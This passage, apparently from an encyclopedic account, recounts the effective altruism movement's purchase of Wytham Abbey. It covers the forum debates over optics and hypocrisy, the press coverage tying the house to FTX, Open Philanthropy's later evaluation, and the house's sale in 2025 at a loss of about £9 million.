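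Jay Bailey asked the critics whether they would have been worried if the charity had turned down a venue that would have saved money, and had paid more for conference halls to protect the movement's image. Eric Herboso, who worked in communications, said he might have been, but he was more concerned that nobody had thought hard about how bad the reaction could get. Another critic said that decision would have raised his opinion of the organisation's competence.

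By Zabel's account, Herboso's suspicion was largely correct. Open Philanthropy had discussed the purchase with its communications team, but mostly in terms of its own reputation as a funder, and she regretted that they had not discussed the wider movement more. She still thought a funder should be very reluctant to reject good grants because of how they look, since it may find it hard to stop once it starts. Hautala thought that the collapse of FTX had made the reaction much worse and harder to predict. The collapse did increase the scale of the reaction, but the contrast between a country house and malaria nets was already apparent when the house was bought.

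There were early signs of harm. Magnus Hambleton, a donor, wrote that friends, colleagues and relatives were messaging him about the house, and that they were now less likely to give to the causes he supported. Another member reported that donors on the movement's Reddit page kept asking whether GiveWell was involved and saying they would stop giving to it if so. GiveWell had nothing to do with the purchase. Nobody had figures for lost donations, so these reports show that the damage spread to uninvolved organisations but not how large it was.

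Arepo wrote that the public had reason to worry that people who control a lot of money will over time get carried away and rationalise things like this. Talk of "optics", in Arepo's view, seemed to assume instead that an irrational public would misunderstand a sound decision. An outsider who sees a group buy itself a beautiful house and then explain why this helps the world has some evidence of self-deception, even if the group happens to be right. Bensinger's advice doesn't answer this argument, because honest and fair people can still deceive themselves.

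As a check, moonjurassic suggested that the people responsible try to remember whether, before the purchase, anyone had raised the arguments against a luxurious venue. Hautala accepted that the danger was real but thought it unfair to call the movement corrupt without strong evidence, since people could reasonably disagree about whether the house was useful. He admitted that he was somewhat uncomfortable with the purchase and with not being more uncomfortable about it.

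### An argument about a bicycle shed

Kulveit thought the debate was a sign of decline. He compared it to C. Northcote Parkinson's story of a committee that approves a nuclear reactor with little discussion, because hardly anyone understands it, and then argues at length about a bicycle shed. The movement was directing billions of dollars towards AI, where far more was at stake, but anyone could form an opinion about a manor house after reading a few tweets. In a later forum discussion, *Is there going to be a post-mortem including an explanation*, a commenter who had organised events at Wytham said that almost nobody criticised groups for renting venues, even ones that cost more per person.

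In reply, nikos argued that how people build a bicycle shed tells others how they might build a reactor. Kulveit conceded that this was a fair argument in general, but thought this purchase revealed little about the people involved, and that what it did reveal was mildly to their credit. Arepo rejected the comparison itself, because £15 million was a lot for one of the movement's projects. The grant for the abbey made up about 30 per cent of EVF's income that year.

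## The "castle" as a symbol, and the sale, 2023 to 2026

Most later critics of the purchase mentioned the house in a sentence or two as evidence of something wrong with effective altruism as a whole, though they disagreed about what that was. They said little about rents or resale values.

Émile Torres, whose tweet had started the row, at first treated the abbey as a matter of money and power. In a May 2023 interview with Current Affairs, *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres said that the movement had $46.1 billion in committed funding before FTX collapsed, and that much of this went straight back into building the movement. Torres cited the "palatial estate" near Oxford as a questionable purchase of that kind. Open Philanthropy did pay for the house under its programme for growing the longtermist community, but the house was a small part of its spending.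 In 2023 it made two grants totalling $129 million for malaria and vitamin A programmes, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). That is more than five times what it gave for the abbey.

By April 2024, when Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF) had decided to sell, Torres was making a different argument. The Daily Beast quoted Torres as saying that reducing ethics to number-crunching could justify virtually any purchase. Torres also recalled that William MacAskill had launched his last book at a New York restaurant with a $438 tasting menu. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on AI at the Center for Humane Technology, tweeted that the backlash annoyed him. He compared the work on AI risk to the Manhattan Project, and thought the price of a house was trivial beside saving humanity. His reply tends to support Torres's point, because it would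 also justify a house at ten times the price. But Torres's claim is open to challenge too, because Open Philanthropy had just redone its calculations on the house and reached an unfavorable result.

*Open Wallets, Empty Hearts*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, used the house as evidence that the movement resembled a cult, with austerity for ordinary members and privileges for leaders, though gwern had found the house cold and about as comfortable as a student hostel. The essay said the £15 million price of the "Effective Altruism Castle" could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. That figure treats the whole price as spent, although EVF could resell the house. The same calculation gives about 2,080 lives for the amount EVF eventually lost. The essay also named the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as the buyer and called it Toby Ord's, after the Oxford philosopher who co-founded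 the movement.

The charge of hypocrisy was stronger than the charge of luxury. Effective altruists often introduced their ideas with a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that anyone would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond, so people should also give up luxuries to save children who are dying far away. Someone who joined because of that argument could reasonably be surprised by a country house. One EA Forum member thought donors were entitled to buy a castle with their own money, but that people who complained had a legitimate grievance because they had joined with the impression that effective altruists did not buy such things, or would at least announce it if they did. The member blamed this on the way the movement recruited.

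### How FTX stayed attached to the house

By 2024 journalists could easily find out who had paid for the house, and most reported it correctly, but they still put FTX in the headline. Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale* (2024) opened with "a charity funded by a failed cryptocurrency platform", and explained two paragraphs later that the money for the house came from a non-crypto source. Godfrey Benjamin's *Oxford Mansion Linked to FTX Charity Lists for £15M*, on the cryptocurrency site Coinspeaker, called the house the "FTX-linked Effective Altruism Castle" and named Open Philanthropy as the source of the grants only after a subheading about the auction of Sam Bankman-Fried's $40 million penthouse. The Daily Beast also named the right donor, but attributed the "humiliating" sale to the movement's entanglement with Bankman-Fried's fraud.

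EVF had taken money from FTX, so these descriptions of the charity were accurate, but they were misleading next to a photograph of a manor house.

The local newsletter Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford's 'effective altruism' dream* described Wytham Abbey's owner, EVF, as a charity funded by Bankman-Fried "among others", and did not mention Open Philanthropy. It suggested that EVF could raise more money by entertaining technology leaders at the house than over coffee in an office block. It also called the house a venue for "lucrative conferences", but EVF had bought it for workshops, and groups did not pay to use it as they would have paid for a rented venue.

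An effective altruist organisation's purchase of a castle in the Czech Republic may have added to the confusion. The New Atlantis listed the castle beside Wytham Abbey. Jan Kulveit, whose organisation had sponsored a venue near Prague, wrote that money passed on from FTX had paid for the Czech property.

### Scott Alexander's defence

The best-known defence came from the blogger Scott Alexander in *My Left Kidney* (2023), an essay about donating a kidney to a stranger. He wrote that the organisers had been running successful conferences but paying too much for venues, and that after looking at many properties they had found the "castle" was the cheapest option in the long run. He found their calculations convincing and admired them for choosing the better option despite how it would look.

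Alexander thought people were judging charity by how much the giver suffered. Living among lepers in the slums of Calcutta sounds horrible, so people assume that anyone who does it must be doing good, whether or not the lepers get any help. They also assume that owning a castle must be fake charity because it sounds delightful. He accepted that this rule of thumb "isn't terrible", since people who suffer for a cause are obviously not in it for themselves. But he objected to turning a reasonable suspicion into an automatic condemnation, which he thought encouraged donors to make photogenic and pointless sacrifices.

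Alexander's argument is a good one against treating the house as proof of bad faith, but his account of the costs was too generous. Wytham Abbey was the most expensive of the three houses that Owen Cotton-Barratt's group visited, and Cotton-Barratt had not claimed that it would certainly cost less than renting. Cotton-Barratt had not published the calculations either, so Alexander was relying on the organisers' description of them.

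### The case for selling from inside the movement

After FTX collapsed, many small effective altruist groups ran short of money. While EVF was still running the house, a forum member listed ten groups that had recently appealed for funds and divided the price of the house, £15 million, by what each needed in a year. It would have funded EA Germany for 66 years and the Center on Long-Term Risk for about 25. Together the ten needed about £3.5 million a year, so the money would have supported them all for just over four years, or nearly eight without the largest, Giving What We Can. Two of the figures were funding gaps rather than full budgets. The forum member had until recently been a trustee of one of the ten, a centre that already hosted retreats and was worth less than 2 per cent as much as the abbey.

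The post also questioned the timing. Defenders had called the house a long-term investment, but many people expected the movement to gain several new billionaire donors within about five years. If they were right, money was worth more at the time than it would be later.

Neel Nanda replied that Open Philanthropy still had billions of dollars and was choosing not to fund some of these groups, and he doubted that another £15 million in cash would change that. Another commenter pointed out that if EVF sold the house, Open Philanthropy would probably cut its grants to EVF by the same amount, so the small groups might never receive the money. These are strong objections to the table of budgets, but they don't show that keeping the house was a good idea. The original writer asked whether EVF would buy a mansion near Oxford if it had £15 million in the bank today, and nobody in the discussion argued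 that it would.

### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

Open Philanthropy had committed to checking whether the venue was worth its cost, and Max Daniel led the assessment. EVF's board then decided to sell, and the project ran out of money at the end of April 2024. Daniel explained his recommendation on the EA Forum.

He weighed three benefits. The first was the rent saved on events that would have happened anyway. The second was events that organisers would not have held without Wytham, because they couldn't get venue funding in time or had no staff to find a venue and arrange food. The third was better events. Guests had told him that the setting suited serious conversation, some groups could stay overnight or longer than they would have elsewhere, and the staff had become experienced hosts.

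He then compared these benefits with the running costs, leaving out the £15 million tied up in the building. The running costs were clearly more than Open Philanthropy was now willing to pay for such benefits, though the benefits would comfortably have outweighed them under the funding bar it used before November 2022.

Berger's account of Open Philanthropy's finances explains how the same house could meet the old bar for funding and miss the new one. Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about half during 2022 and then recovered about half of the loss. It had also expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to work on global catastrophic risks, so FTX's collapse cut the money it expected for that field by more than half. As a rough rule, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns to funding are logarithmic, which means that if total spending halves, the next dollar does twice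 as much good. If the bar doubled as a result, a grant that did one and a half times as much good as the old bar required would fall a quarter short of the new one. FTX's collapse was a large part of why Open Philanthropy stopped paying for Wytham Abbey, although FTX itself had not funded the house.

Daniel also considered whether the venue would improve. He saw reasons to expect lower costs and greater benefits, and thought this was a much closer call, but he was not optimistic enough to recommend more funding. He then asked whether EVF should keep the house if somebody else paid to run it. He compared the likely returns on property and shares, estimated the rental income EVF was giving up, and concluded that holding the house cost too much for any realistic outside funder to make up the difference.

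Cotton-Barratt, who was briefly consulted, admitted that he had underestimated the cost of staff and maintenance, and that the venue had hosted somewhat fewer excellent events than he had hoped. He was still not sure he agreed with the decision. His best guess was that further funding would look unwise in 2026 but quite wise by the early 2030s, because the project was improving and the community would probably grow.

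Neither man published the number of events or the running costs. The project's website listed eleven workshops, though forum members said that at least one recurred every term and that others probably went unlisted. Daniel's account is the best available explanation of why Open Philanthropy withdrew, but outsiders cannot check his result.

### Whether reputation drove the sale

Oliver Habryka, who ran a similar venue in Berkeley, thought the real reason for the sale was public relations. He argued that EVF would have to sell at a huge loss or leave the house empty for years, and that neither made economic sense. Open Philanthropy staff had told him that they now gave much more weight to reputation in grantmaking. He worried that any sufficiently large online mob could now force a valuable project to close. He compared the sale to a hypothetical case in which GiveWell leaves a sanitation charity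 off its list because donors find the subject disgusting, even though the charity easily beats its other recommendations.

Berger had given him some reason for suspicion. In March 2024 Berger wrote that he had been wrong not to object to the original grant as Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. He had thought it posed no major risk to his own organisation, so he did not think it was his place to stop it. He had "missed how something that could be parodied as an 'effective altruist castle'" would come to symbolise hypocrisy and self-servingness, and would harm people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. In future he wanted a higher bar for spending that might look profligate and harm other people.

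Berger regretted the purchase of the house, but not that the grant had later fallen below the funding bar. He argued that when a funder's expected money halves, some of its old grants should no longer look worthwhile, and that if they all still do, the funder was too cautious before. Cotton-Barratt told Habryka that most of the reputational damage to the movement had already happened by 2024, so Berger could wish he had stopped the purchase and still have been willing to keep funding a venue that was worth its running costs.

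Daniel said publicity was one of his top ten considerations but not one of his top three. It ranked behind the venue's track record, the limits set by its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and assumptions about which kinds of events are valuable. Publicity mattered mainly because some organisations might avoid holding events there. Some of these organisations were more worried about being linked to effective altruism in general than to the house.

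He also said that if the house had looked better value, he would have spent more time on the wider damage to the movement, which he guessed would have been a moderately strong reason against funding it. He expected senior staff, and possibly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to look harder than usual at a recommendation to continue, and this probably affected how hard he looked for unlikely ways to save the project. So Habryka was probably right that a mildly positive result might not have saved the house. But the result was negative, and Habryka had suspected that nobody had done a proper analysis.

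Habryka later narrowed his complaint to EVF's decision to stop hosting events while it looked for a buyer. By Daniel's figures, this decision was reasonable too, because the events were not worth their running costs even if the building was free. But stopping them saved less than it appears, because the empty Grade I listed house still needed maintenance.

Other forum members thought reputation was a good reason to sell. One argued that organisers whose budgets had been cut were losing time and morale defending a "castle", and that future donors might avoid a movement that kept one. On this view, the GiveWell analogy fails because GiveWell is meant to give unbiased recommendations, whereas a conference house exists partly to attract people and money to other work. Habryka answered that judging projects by appearances distorts people's incentives in both cases.

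### A loss of £9 million

EVF put the house on the market in May 2024 for £15 million, slightly more than it had paid. Bloomberg, in *Inside Wytham Abbey, the £15 Million Castle Effective Altruism Must Sell*, calculated that the purchase price equalled £16.2 million after inflation, and reported that country houses were taking longer to sell. People on the forum argued about whether a loss of about £1 million would matter.

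By August 2025 the asking price was £5.95 million. EVF completed the sale on 11 November 2025, and its accounts later confirmed that an unnamed buyer had paid that sum, as Civil Society News reported. EVF therefore lost £9.03 million, or 60 per cent of what it had paid, before sale costs. This was nearly three times the £3.34 million the UK charity had agreed to repay FTX's creditors.

Claire Zabel's team had estimated the real cost of the house in the low millions of dollars, but the loss was about $12 million, more than even the most cautious defenders had allowed for in 2022. To recover this through saved rent alone, the house would have had to replace about 110 events at £82,000 each, the top of Zabel's range. That is roughly one a week for the two years that EVF ran it, before staff costs. Longer use would have spread the loss over more events, but Open Philanthropy had always kept the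 option of stopping early.

The house sold for about £220 a square foot; EVF had paid £555. Cotton-Barratt's argument for choosing the most expensive house depended on the house keeping its value. EVF could not have lost £9 million by reselling the £6 million house that his group rejected, although it might never have recovered the cost of repairs.

EVF attributed the low price to the market for country estates, and said it had set the final guide price on the advice of Savills and other property experts. Some forum members thought EVF had sold in a hurry to escape the bad publicity. Others replied that 18 months was not obviously a hurry, and that EVF had probably overpaid for an unusual building with few potential buyers and high maintenance costs. The sale price alone cannot show how much overpaying in 2022, a weaker market and impatience each contributed to the loss. A buyer completed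 the purchase about three months after the £5.95 million price appeared, so EVF might have got more by waiting.

Waiting to sell would also have cost money. At the rate of return that critics had used in 2022, £5.95 million would have earned about £400,000 a year, and upkeep might have cost a similar amount if Habryka's estimate for his Berkeley hotel is a guide. To break even, EVF would then have needed the price to rise by about 13 per cent a year. EVF said it did not want to speculate on property prices, and it was poorly placed to do so because it had been planning since 2023 to turn its projects into independent organisations and close.

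EVF had promised the proceeds to "high-impact charities". It later added that it would spend some of the money on its own general costs, because it considered itself a high-impact charity. Oxford Clarion found this hilarious, but the original grant had allowed this use of the money. The £5.95 million would have supported the ten small groups on the forum member's list for about 20 months.
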